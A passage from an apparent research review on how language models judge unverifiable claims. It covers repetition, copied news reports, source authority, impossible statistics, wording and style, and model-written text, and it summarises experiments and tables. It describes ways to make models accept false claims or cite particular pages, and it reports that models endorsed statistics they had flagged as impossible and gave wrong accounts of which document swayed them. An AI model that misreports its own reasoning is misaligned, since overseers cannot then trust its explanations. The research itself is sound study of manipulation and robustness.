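People similarly tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before, which is known as the illusory truth effect. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, looked for this effect in four small models that read a simulated social media feed and rated its claims. Only Gemma-3-4B showed it clearly. Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated claims higher on every quality, not just truth. Llama-3.1-8B rated them slightly truer but lower in other respects, and GPT-5-nano was mildly sceptical of them. The results from choosing between two tables therefore may not apply to every setting where a model sees a claim more than once.

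### Training a model to ignore repetition

An instruction to assess the sources and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to answer as the original would have answered without the repetition. The original model saw two conflicting tables once each. The copy saw them either in the same form or with one table repeated, and training reduced this quantity:

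loss = 0.2 × D(original ‖ copy, no repetition) + 0.8 × D(original ‖ copy, one table repeated)

D is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities and equals zero when they are the same. The first part keeps the copy's ordinary source preferences close to the original's, and the second penalises the copy for changing its answer because of repetition. The researchers then trained the copy for another 200 steps on the first part alone.

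They trained the copy on facts about 12 entities, using newspapers and named people as sources. They then tested it on the other 361 entities with government agencies and social media users, source types it hadn't seen in training, and added an instruction to consider the sources' credibility. In comparisons between a government agency and no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points (79.2%). The model kept 72.5% of its preference for the agency without repetition, which fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points. Against social media users, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%.

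The researchers tried this on one small model and only with exact repeats, which ordinary software could have removed before they reached the model. The training also reduced the difference between how the copy responded to two users with separate tables and to two users who shared one. The researchers intended this, but a model trained this way could also give too little weight to reports that really are independent.

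### Copies and independent reports

Repeated claims are common in real news. For *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English-language news articles and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. In a sample they examined, most matches came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner or licensed articles. A reader who finds a claim on three websites may therefore have found only one report.

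They tested this on four models, using 80 false claims about invented people. The models saw reports from invented outlets and judged whether each claim was true. In one condition, a note said that all the reports were reprints of the same news agency story. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three different wordings | Three copies with note |
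|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so they were responding to the reports and not to any sign of truth. Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, so the number of outlets affected it more than the number of copies. phi4 accepted 62% in the same case, so it responded to repetition as well. More copies didn't always increase acceptance, which fell to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4 with ten copies.

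Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that consistently used the note, but it overcorrected. Three reprints of one story should count for as much as one report. The model accepted 64% of the claims from one report, but none from three reprints with the note. When Metales and colleagues let it answer "Unsure", it did so every time. It may have treated the note as a warning about the claim, not just as information about the number of sources.

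A different solution is to remove the copies before the model reads them. In a simulated stream of news, showing only one report from each group of copies cut the share of copied lies that the models accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and reduced their acceptance of true claims by at most 4.2 points. But this method relies on similar wording. When three language models each rewrote 200 articles, it matched none of the rewritten versions to the originals. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which software sorts retrieved records into groups before they reach the model.

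Many related reports are neither copies nor fully independent. Two journalists might rely on the same press release but each make some calls of their own. For numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, a standard formula gives the number of independent reports they are worth:

effective number of reports = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

Here k is the number of reports and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5, three reports are worth 1.5 independent ones, ten are worth about 1.8, and no number of reports is worth more than two.

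In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) examined the same problem with yes-or-no questions for which they could calculate the exact probability of each answer. Two sources gave three reports each, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. When both answers are equally likely at first and one source's three reports agree, the probability that they are right is 86% if their errors are independent, 74% if the correlation is 0.3 and 65% if the reports always match.

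The prompts told the models how closely the reports were related, and some also told them to count each source only once. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this rule exactly in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probabilities because the rule made them discard useful evidence. The rule made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the errors were independent but better when the reports always matched. Counting each source once is therefore a good rule for pure copies, but it is too strict for reports that share a source and also add information.

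### When deference to institutions is reasonable

A model can reasonably give more weight to an institution that is more likely to be right about the subject. A civil registry records births, so a model has good reason to trust it about a date of birth over a random username. If a model ignores the source of a claim it can't check, it discards some of the little evidence it has.

The preference becomes a bias when models give a source more weight than its accuracy justifies. Schuster and colleagues' ranking can't show whether this happens, because invented agencies and newspapers have no record of being right or wrong. The real news sites that Ashkinaze and colleagues studied have independent reliability ratings, but the models' answers hardly reflected the differences in reliability. Song and colleagues' search experiments provide the clearest evidence of bias, since models often chose a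 result that met fewer of the user's requirements because they favoured the website.

A fixed ranking of governments, newspapers and individuals would also be wrong for many questions. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but note that outside interests can capture or lobby an institution, and that people from marginalised groups can be more credible than the official account. A police force may be the best source for the time of an arrest but a poor one for whether its officers mistreated the prisoner. Schuster and colleagues also cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Oppenheimer was an individual, but he knew the subject, while *Pravda* served a government with an interest in what readers believed.

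Claims made by a majority of sources need the same scrutiny. If a company filing names one new chief executive and 20 websites name another, the model should check where the websites got the name. The filing is much better evidence if all 20 copied one anonymous post, but it might be out of date if several of them spoke to board members separately.

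## Detail, signs of rigour and internal consistency

A text can give readers reasons to believe or doubt it even when they know nothing about its source. Specificity is how much checkable detail the text contains, such as names, dates and amounts. Signs of rigour are descriptions of methods and statistics that suggest careful work. A text is internally consistent if all its parts can be true at once.

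A reader who knows nothing about a subject can still check whether a text contradicts itself. Suppose an article reports that a small company's sales rose by 15%, from $40 million to $50 million. That would be a rise of 25%, so at least one of the three figures is wrong. A model could check a report of an event after its training cutoff in the same way, though a report with no contradictions can still be false.

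Each added detail is one more thing that could be wrong, so a detailed story is less probable than its outline. But people who know what happened can usually supply details, and details make a false story easier to check. By Bayes' rule, detail is evidence for a claim only if true reports contain it more often than false ones. That difference shrinks when anyone can use a language model to invent a sample size or a date.

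### Coherent and incoherent passages

Two well-known papers on knowledge conflicts seem to reach opposite results. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the answer in a passage with another name or number. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, but the model still answered Germany. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting a different answer from the one the model gave from memory. The new answer was correct if the model's own was wrong, and false otherwise. One passage named Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and mentioned its royal palace and museums. When every passage contradicted the model's own answer, the memorisation ratio on questions about people, places and creative works was only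 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

Jeripity Venkata contrasts the 2021 experiments, where models kept their own answer about 47% of the time, with the later ones, where models followed the text about 96% of the time. He argues that coherence explains the difference, because a swapped name can clash with the rest of its passage.

Neither figure reflects the range of results in its study. The 96% matches ChatGPT's result, but the other seven models ranged from 84% to 98% on the same questions. The 2021 results vary much more. For the main model, the memorisation ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared there, and 1.5% on new questions with new answers. The ratio also rose with model size, reaching at least 50% for the largest model on the familiar material.

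This pattern points to a difference in method. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5, an early Google model, meaning they trained it further to answer a particular set of questions. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) attributes the tendency to repeat memorised answers in such tests almost entirely to fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues used general-purpose models, told them to answer from the passage, and offered three options, including "Uncertain". Part of the gap would probably remain even if the passages had been equally coherent.

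The best evidence for the coherence explanation comes from the later study, in which Xie and colleagues gave the same eight models both kinds of passage. The models often kept their own answers when a name had been swapped, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2, but mostly gave them up when the passage was newly written. In one swapped passage, London was the capital of the USA and had the Washington Monument, but ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C.

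Even this comparison doesn't isolate coherence. The new passages also argued for their answers, often with invented facts, and the researchers kept only those that a separate model judged to support the answer. The passage about Néma cited the French government's website. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that he didn't vary the quality of the evidence in his own experiment, where a single false sentence with no supporting detail swayed four of the five models almost every time. A lone sentence has no surrounding text to contradict it, so when nothing else in the context competes with a claim, the absence of a contradiction may matter more than supporting detail.

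Detail matters more when two texts disagree. Xie and colleagues showed ChatGPT one passage supporting its own answer and one opposing it. ChatGPT chose the opposing answer 56.7% of the time when a full passage supported that answer, but 18.8% when the researchers cut the passage to the answer alone. Cutting the passage that supported ChatGPT's own answer made almost no difference, presumably because the model could supply the missing support from memory. When a model can't check a claim, it has no such support for either answer, so detail would probably help whichever answer it supported.

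*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models by replacing a one-sentence false claim, such as a wrong capital city, with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. Every model became more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points (range 1 to 57).

To test whether length alone was responsible, they kept the single sentence and added unrelated text about plant cells. This raised adoption from 29% to 93% in one of the older Pythia models, but the effect was inconsistent in newer families, and in some models adoption fell by as much as 39 percentage points. Length therefore can't explain why a relevant passage helped in every model. The wording of the question could matter even more than the passage, since it changed how often a model gave its memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points.

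The incoherence in the swapped passages depends partly on outside knowledge. Someone who knew nothing about the United States would see nothing wrong with a London that has a Washington Monument. Longpre and colleagues also tried nonsensical swaps, such as putting a person's name where a date belonged. When text replaced a number or date, the model returned to the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to the training questions, but rarely on unfamiliar ones.

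### Six ways to present an estimate

Pradhan and Goley tested consistency more directly, with claims that no model could have learned in training. Their workplace threads were about a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign, and the spread of a disease in a county. The four sources in each thread were a senior colleague, an outside institution, an in-house analyst and a third party. The researchers varied how the analyst presented the estimate and how many of the other sources agreed with it. These changes, combined with smaller ones, produced 2,304 versions of each thread. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think.

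The table shows the six presentations for customer retention. The last column covers all three subjects and gives the lowest and highest share of cases in which any of the six models named the analyst as the most credible source when the analyst disagreed with everyone else.

| Presentation | Example | Analyst named most credible |
|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | A model of customer losses gives about 75% | 7–36% |
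| Plausible method | 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts, corrected for comparing several customer groups | 62–98% |
| Plausible method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 72–78% | 78–100% |
| Plausible method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 74.97–75.03% | 76–100% |
| Unsuitable method | Technical terms that don't fit the task | 16–64% |
| Unsuitable method, with statistics | The same terms, with a measure of how well the model fits | 26–78% |

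A plausible method made the largest difference. When models gave a numerical estimate, adding such a method with valid statistics to a bare claim raised the Source Preference Index by 0.445 on average, from 0.24 for Qwen to 0.67 for OLMo. Disclosing a conflict of interest changed the index by only 0.018, and emphasising the senior colleague's rank had no measurable effect. But the disclosures were subtle. In one, the analyst mentioned having used the same model when first finding the company as an investment.

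Unsuitable jargon gave the analyst little influence over the models' estimates. When asked to choose a source, most models also treated the jargon much like a bare claim, but OLMo chose the analyst in 78% of cases when the jargon came with statistics. The models evidently distinguished to some extent between suitable and unsuitable methods, though some did so less reliably than others.

The 74% figure for impossible statistics describes only the extra influence that statistics add to a plausible method:

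share recovered = (index with impossible statistics − index with method only) ÷ (index with valid statistics − index with method only)

Suppose the index is 0.40 with the method alone and 0.50 with valid statistics. Impossible statistics would then raise it to about 0.474. A careful reader should instead give the analyst less weight than when given the method alone, because an impossible number suggests an error or fabrication.

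The average combines very different results for different subjects. Pradhan and Goley calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, averaged over different patterns of agreement. In the retention threads, Opus gave the analyst 60% with the method alone, 72% with valid statistics and 60% with impossible ones. Sonnet's figures were 44%, 66% and 44%, and GPT-5.4's were 45%, 62% and 46%. All three models therefore gave the analyst almost the same share with the impossible interval as with the method alone. In the disease threads, however, Opus gave the analyst 75% with valid statistics and 84% with impossible ones. Whether a model credits a bad statistic therefore seems to depend partly on how easy the flaw is to see.

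### Working out what is impossible

A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty that comes from observing a limited sample. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a percentage, a simple calculation starts with the standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary from sample to sample:

standard error = √[0.75 × (1 − 0.75) ÷ 2,400] ≈ 0.0088, or 0.88 percentage points

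95% interval = 75% ± 1.96 × 0.88 points ≈ 73.3% to 76.7%

The expected width is about 3.5 percentage points. The analyst's interval of 74.97% to 75.03% is 0.06 points wide, about 58 times too narrow, and would require about 8 million accounts. The valid version, 72% to 78%, is wider than the simple calculation gives, as expected after a correction for comparing several groups.

The customer count also shows that the interval is too narrow. If 1,800 of 2,400 customers stayed, the retention rate is exactly 75%. If one more had stayed, it would be 75.04%, which is outside the interval. The analyst was therefore claiming a margin of error for the underlying rate that is smaller than the effect of one customer on the observed rate.

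The flaws in the other threads are harder to find. In the advertising example, the analyst compared 14 market areas and reported a p-value of 0.00003, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the campaign had no effect. Pradhan and Goley assume the analyst used a permutation test, which compares the actual result with the results from every possible way of dividing the areas into two groups of seven. There are 3,432 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ 3,432, or about 0.0003. But the analyst's message didn't name the test, so a reader could reasonably miss the contradiction.

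In the disease example, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between estimates from wastewater and from clinics. According to Pradhan and Goley, noise in both measurements limits the correlation to about 0.75, and the highest published value is about 0.87. A reader can't find this flaw from the text alone, without knowing how reliable such measurements are. Of the three statistics, only the confidence interval clearly contradicts other information in the message.

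### Spotting a flaw and trusting the source anyway

Pradhan and Goley tested whether the models could detect these flaws by showing them the analyst's message alone and asking them to review it for statistical problems. The models criticised every message, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that identified the actual flaw. They also had another model read the reasoning that five of the six models wrote before answering in the threads, as GPT-5.4's reasoning wasn't available.

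| Subject | Impossible statistic | Identified when reviewed alone | Questioned in the thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | Interval 0.06 points wide | 95–100% | 12–29% |
| Advertising | p-value of 0.00003 | 0–23% | 1–5% |
| Disease | Correlation of 0.97 | 20–97% | 1–6% |

We can learn little from the advertising results about whether models have an ability they don't use, since most models couldn't find that flaw even when they looked for it. For the other two subjects, the models could usually find the flaw when they looked for it, but they rarely mentioned it in the threads.

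Even when the models noticed a problem with the analyst's statistics, they often endorsed the analyst anyway. In the retention threads, Opus did this in 65% of such cases, Sonnet in 48% and Haiku in 77%. When Opus reviewed only the analyst's message, it calculated the expected interval and said the analyst's was roughly 50 times too narrow. In one thread, it called the same interval "extraordinarily narrow", but then described the estimate as the most methodologically rigorous and answered 75%. In a disease thread, Opus noted that the correlation might be a sign of a badly fitted model, then cited it as a reason to trust the analyst. In one case, Qwen decided to assume that a suspicious interval was correct.

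These figures are approximate. One of the researchers labelled 100 pieces of reasoning by hand for whether the model had questioned a source, and 81 of the labels matched the automatic ones.

Endorsing the analyst can be reasonable, because eighteen months of customer data may still be better evidence than a colleague's impression, even if the analyst made a mistake in the interval. It is more clearly a mistake to count the impossible number in the analyst's favour, as Opus did with the correlation.

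The thread also differs from the review in two ways. It adds three other sources, and it replaces the request to find errors with a request for an estimate. People, too, overlook mistakes in documents they aren't proofreading. A fairer comparison would ask for an estimate from the analyst's message alone, or for a statistical review of the whole thread.

Step-by-step reasoning didn't solve the problem, as three Claude models and Qwen showed the same pattern with it switched on and off. OLMo's developer has released versions from several stages of its post-training. Between the first and last stages, the gap in the index between suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, but the gap between valid and impossible statistics rose only from 0.02 to 0.06.

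### Signals inside the models

Pradhan and Goley also looked for signs of these distinctions in the internal numbers of Qwen and OLMo. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to use these numbers to tell two kinds of message apart. They trained each probe on one subject and tested it on another, so that a high score wouldn't just reflect the first subject's vocabulary. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

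The average score for suitable versus unsuitable methods in the threads was 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. For valid versus impossible statistics, it was 0.52 and 0.56 in the threads, but 0.87 and 0.88 when the models read the analyst's message alone. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the models have a signal for invalid statistics but lose it when they combine several sources.

That conclusion needs some qualification. The averages for messages read alone count a consistently wrong probe as a success, because it still separates the two kinds of message. Probes trained on the disease messages labelled every retention and advertising message the wrong way round, so the models may not have had a general signal for "impossible" even when they read messages alone. A probe trained and tested only on retention threads detected the impossible interval in OLMo almost perfectly, with a score of 0.995,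 so information about the interval was still present in the thread, though the probe may have detected only its unusual digits.

Another experiment tested which words influenced the estimate. The researchers scrambled the model's internal representation of the analyst's method and statistics, then restored it one layer at a time to see how far the estimate moved back towards its original value. The results were nearly the same for valid and impossible statistics. The words had a large effect when the analyst stood alone, but very little when most other sources agreed with the analyst. The researchers made the models answer immediately to simplify the measurement, so this experiment can't show what happens during longer reasoning.

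### Asking for a check

Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the models' instructions. A general request to think critically made little difference. A request to check that each source's statistics were consistent lowered trust in impossible statistics, substantially in four of the six models, but also lowered trust in valid ones. The third addition was a checklist of the kinds of flaw in the experiment, including precision too high for the sample size. This is unrealistic because a developer would have to know in advance what might be wrong.

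The table gives the Source Preference Index before and after they added the checklist, when the analyst disagreed with everyone else.

| Model | Impossible statistics: before | Impossible statistics: after | Valid statistics: before | Valid statistics: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
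| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, so it did help them tell good numbers from bad. For Opus the gap grew from 0.01 to 0.22, and for GPT-5.4 from 0.10 to 0.28, with hardly any loss of trust in valid statistics. Pradhan and Goley nevertheless describe the result as blanket scepticism, because no model substantially lowered its trust in impossible statistics without also lowering its trust in valid ones. The checklist also made Opus and Sonnet give much less weight to a sound analysis and made Qwen and OLMo give more weight to a flawed one.

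### How far the thread generalises

The threads suit the study of uncheckable claims because the models could not know the true retention rate and had to rely on what the sources wrote. But the analyst was usually the only source to describe a method in any detail. The senior colleague offered an impression and the others mostly gave a figure with little explanation, so almost any credible account of a method would stand out. If two analysts had described equally good methods and only one had reported an impossible interval, the flaw might have determined which analyst the models trusted.

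The models had to answer with a single number, so they also couldn't give the most sensible response. A person who noticed the interval would ask the analyst to check it before using the estimate. Pradhan and Goley ran no human comparison, so the threads can't show whether busy colleagues would do better. They cite an earlier finding that meaningless equations made non-experts rate research more highly, so people are susceptible to the appearance of rigour too.

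Each subject had only one kind of statistical flaw, and spotting two of the three required specialist knowledge or an assumption about the analyst's method. Plain contradictions, such as two different dates for the same appointment, may be easier for a model to notice and act on. The tested models are also older than today's strongest models. The result is most relevant to software that asks a model to combine several reports into one figure without first checking each one. Reviewing each source separately could catch errors like the impossible interval, but if the reviewer also criticised every valid message, as all six models did, the software would still need a way to identify the criticisms that matter.

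## Relevance, wording and style

Two texts can make the same claim and offer the same evidence for it, but differ in relevance, linguistic form and style. Relevance is how directly a text addresses the question. Linguistic form is the kind of sentence used to express the claim, such as a plain statement, a question, a command or a report of what someone believes. Style covers tone, vocabulary and readability.

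Only some of these differences are evidence of truth. Relevance helps a reader choose what to read, but it doesn't show that a page is correct. A page headed "Who will run Home Depot next?" is relevant even if it names the wrong person. Wording can be better evidence. Someone who writes that Richard McPhail "might" get the job is probably less sure than someone who writes that he will, and "if Decker resigned, McPhail would take over" doesn't report an appointment at all. Style is weak evidence at best, because careful organisations often write formally, but anyone else can too.

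### Relevance against style on real web pages

Much of the later research builds on Wan and colleagues' experiment with web pages on disputed questions. GPT-4 wrote yes-no questions in 191 subject categories, and the researchers searched Google for pages on each side. They left out web addresses, dates and headings, and kept the passage from each page that best matched the question. The set for Llama 2 Chat had 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs. Of these paragraphs, 912 were paired with enough opposing ones to calculate a win rate, the share of pairings in which the model's answer agreed with the paragraph.

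Across five models, a paragraph's readability and number of different words weren't related to its win rate. Positive sentiment and predictable wording had small effects that varied by model. The strongest predictor of a high win rate was how similar the paragraph was in meaning to the question, as measured by a separate search model. Sharing a phrase with the question also predicted a higher win rate, but less strongly. Similarity didn't strongly predict win rates for GPT-4, but that analysis covered only 38 paragraphs, compared with 242 to 334 for the other models.

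Relevant pages might also contain better arguments, so the researchers edited paragraphs that supported "yes" and measured the effect. Four edits raised relevance, for example by adding keywords or placing the question at the top. Six others made the language more technical or the tone more confident, or added material such as scientific references or an author's contact details. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this control, the relevance edits substantially raised win rates, while the others had no effect or lowered them.

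Two of the relevance edits also made the answer clearer. One added a sentence stating the answer, and the other emphasised the sentences that already gave it. The edit that added only a statement of which question the text was about is the best evidence for relevance itself, because it gave no information about the answer.

Some style edits also changed the content. One rewrite for objectivity changed a statement that landlines are "probably more secure" than mobile phones to one that they "may" be, which weakened the claim. The models were not wrong to give no weight to the added scientific references, even though people often find references credible. Claude Instant added them without looking anything up, so many were presumably invented.

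Relevance can also be a sensible reason to prefer a paragraph. When the question was whether coral snakes live in Africa, one page reported that Old World species do, while another listed only places in the United States. Both can be accurate, but only the first answers the question.

### Newer models and search tools

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) extended this design to newer models and to groups of about nine documents per question. Larger models changed their answers less. On a curve fitted to ten Llama and Qwen models, the average change in the probability of "yes" falls from about 18 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 12 at 70 billion.

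Paraphrases of a single document also changed models' answers more often than separate documents did. When all the documents opposed a model's first answer, paraphrases reversed it in 70% to 77% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 63% to 68% for separate documents. However, Naphade didn't test individual features of style.

More evidence on style comes from research for website owners who want AI search tools to cite their pages. According to *MillStone* (2025), Aggarwal and colleagues found in 2024 that adding statistics and quotations to a text was highly effective at raising its rank in these tools. This seems to contradict Wan and colleagues.

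In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested the same kinds of edit on GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and measured how much earlier each model cited an edited document. With GPT-4o-mini, a more authoritative tone moved documents up by at most 0.11 places, and on debate questions, adding statistics moved them down by 0.8 places. Placing a document first in the context moved it up by 0.7 to 2.8 places. None of the edits helped significantly when the models answered questions rather than recommended products. Puerto and colleagues attribute the more positive earlier results to a different measure, the share of the answer that discusses the document.

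Two studies have partly conflicting findings about which pages AI search tools cite. In *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), pages received more citations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity when their best paragraph closely matched the question. Commonly recommended additions, such as a list of frequently asked questions, made no difference. By contrast, *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) found more citations for pages with statistics, accurate technical terms and references in the text. Pages with an authoritative tone had 25% lower odds of citation.

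Pages with statistics had an advantage mostly in the search step. Their odds of being retrieved were 2.1 times as high as those of other pages, but once retrieved, their odds of being cited were only 1.17 times as high. They may also be more likely to contain the specific facts needed to answer the test questions. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that such effects depend on the question. For example, a recent date helps with current events but not necessarily with a stable definition. None of these studies measured whether models adopted a page's claims, which a model can reject even while citing the page.

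### The linguistic form of a claim

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested whether the same claim is more persuasive in some forms than in others. They took 3,462 facts, replaced each correct answer with a wrong one, and expressed the false claim in 19 ways. They gave the resulting 65,778 statements, called EoBench, to 18 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, and asked about both the false answer and the true one. They counted a model as following the text only if it accepted the false answer and rejected the true one.

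context-following rate = answers that follow the text ÷ (answers that follow the text + answers that keep the known fact)

The rate excludes inconsistent answers, so if a model follows 60 of 100 statements, keeps the fact in 20 cases and answers inconsistently in the other 20, its rate is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. The researchers left out two models that knew too few of the facts, and ranked the 19 forms for each of the 16 remaining models. Ten forms ranked significantly higher or lower than chance would predict.

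| Form or tone | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking to a child | Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London. | More persuasive |
| Command | Remember that London is the capital of France. | More persuasive |
| Formal tone | The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London. | More persuasive |
| Appeal to authority | According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London. | More persuasive |
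| Supposition | Suppose London is the capital of France. | More persuasive |
| Emotional appeal | Just accept the truth that London is the capital of France! | More persuasive |
| Counterfactual | If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France. | Less persuasive |
| Report of a belief | My brother believes the capital of France is London. | Less persuasive |
| Weak certainty | The capital of France might be London. | Less persuasive |
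| Question | Isn't London the capital of France? | Less persuasive |

Some of these differences are reasonable. A careful reader would also give less weight to "might" or to a brother's opinion, and the effect of authority matches the preference for institutions that Schuster and colleagues found. But a formal or childish tone isn't evidence for or against a claim. The models also didn't consistently discount hearsay or sarcasm, although a sarcastic remark usually means the opposite of its literal words.

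The high rates for commands and suppositions may not reflect trust. "Suppose" introduces a claim for the sake of argument, so a model that then answers "London" may just be following the prompt.

Expressions of strong certainty weren't significantly more persuasive than average. Wan and colleagues also found that a more confident tone didn't help, so doubtful wording seems to reduce persuasiveness more than confident wording increases it.

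In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models generally followed the false statements less often. The post-trained Qwen models showed no such decline. Post-training usually reduced context-following, but it raised Qwen3-8B's rate by about 18 percentage points. In several families, the difference in rates between kinds of wording grew with model size, so larger models can be harder to persuade overall but more sensitive to phrasing.

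All the claims in EoBench were false, and the researchers counted only facts that each model had answered correctly without seeing the claim. Applying the results to claims a model can't check is therefore an inference. The effect of model size is the least likely to carry over. Du and colleagues suggest that larger models resist false claims because they store more knowledge, but that knowledge wouldn't help them judge a claim about an event after their training cutoff.

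The effect of hedging is more likely to carry over to claims a model can't check, because "might" signals doubt regardless of what the reader knows. The effect could be stronger for these claims, since the model has little else to judge them by, or weaker, since models adopt most of them anyway, as GPT-5.1 did in Lai and Huang's test. Researchers could find out by putting claims about invented people and companies into the same 19 forms.

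### Passages written by language models

A search may return text that another language model wrote. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested how GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models handle such text when it conflicts with Wikipedia. For each trivia question, the tested model saw two passages of about 100 words, one from Wikipedia and one that a language model had written for the question, and only one of them led to the correct answer.

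When the model-written passage was right, the models answered 71% to 95% of the questions correctly. When Wikipedia was right, they answered only 15% to 22% correctly, although they had answered all of these questions correctly from the Wikipedia passage alone. The researchers summarised the preference as follows:

preference = (share following model-written text − share following Wikipedia) ÷ (share following model-written text + share following Wikipedia)

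They then tested three explanations. The first was that a model favours its own passage because the passage agrees with its memory. But GPT-3.5 still favoured its own passage when its unaided answer matched neither passage. It followed its own 68% of the time and the Wikipedia passage 13% of the time, a preference score of 0.68. It favoured passages by Llama 2 almost as strongly, with a score of 0.63.

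Relevance explained more of the preference for model-written passages over Wikipedia passages. On one set of questions where Wikipedia was right, word overlap with the question, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.37 for the model-written passages and 0.18 for the Wikipedia passages. The preference generally grew as this gap widened. The model-written passages often repeated the question's phrasing, while the Wikipedia passages required the reader to recognise a synonym or draw an inference.

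The completeness of a text also affected the preference. The search system had cut Wikipedia articles into fixed-length pieces, which could separate a statement from its explanation. When the researchers cut longer model-written texts to the same length, the preference fell in both models they examined most closely.

| Model and question set | Complete model-written passage | Cut model-written passage |
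|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B, Natural Questions | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | 0.62 | 0.28 |

Cutting only at the end of a sentence gave almost the same results, so broken sentences had little to do with it.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested the effect of style alone by having GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B paraphrase human passages without changing the facts. Neither model clearly preferred its own paraphrases when it answered questions, and Llama tended to prefer the human versions. When the models instead wrote new passages from a question and its answer, GPT-3.5 chose the model-written passage in 86% of cases on one set of questions and 75% on another, while Llama chose it in 38% and 57%. At least for GPT-3.5, a close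 fit to the question seems to matter more than a machine-like style.

One weakness of this comparison is that both passages gave the same answer, so the researchers had to ask the model which one it had used. Such reports are unreliable. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document had most influenced its answer, then checked by removing each document in turn. The model was right on only 26% of 200 questions.

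Chen and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on these reports. One of the passages they supplied contained a false answer. Even on questions that a model had failed five times without any text, it chose the true answer 57% to 75% of the time. The models couldn't recall these answers, so they may have noticed that a false one was implausible or didn't fit the rest of its passage.

Style may have more influence when a model chooses between products than when it looks for a fact. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), models mostly preferred products and research papers with model-written descriptions over those with human-written ones. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of these choices, including some between films. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

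The models showed little sign of favouring their own writing. On average, a model chose its own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than its general preferences and the appeal of the text would predict, a difference that could be due to chance. Evidently, the models all prefer text that any of them might have written.

Search models can also favor model-written text before the answering model reads anything. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) examined about 57.6 million query-document pairs. The search models tended to give higher scores to passages with predictable wording and distinctive vocabulary, and model-written passages had more of both than human-written ones.

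### Constructed and natural documents

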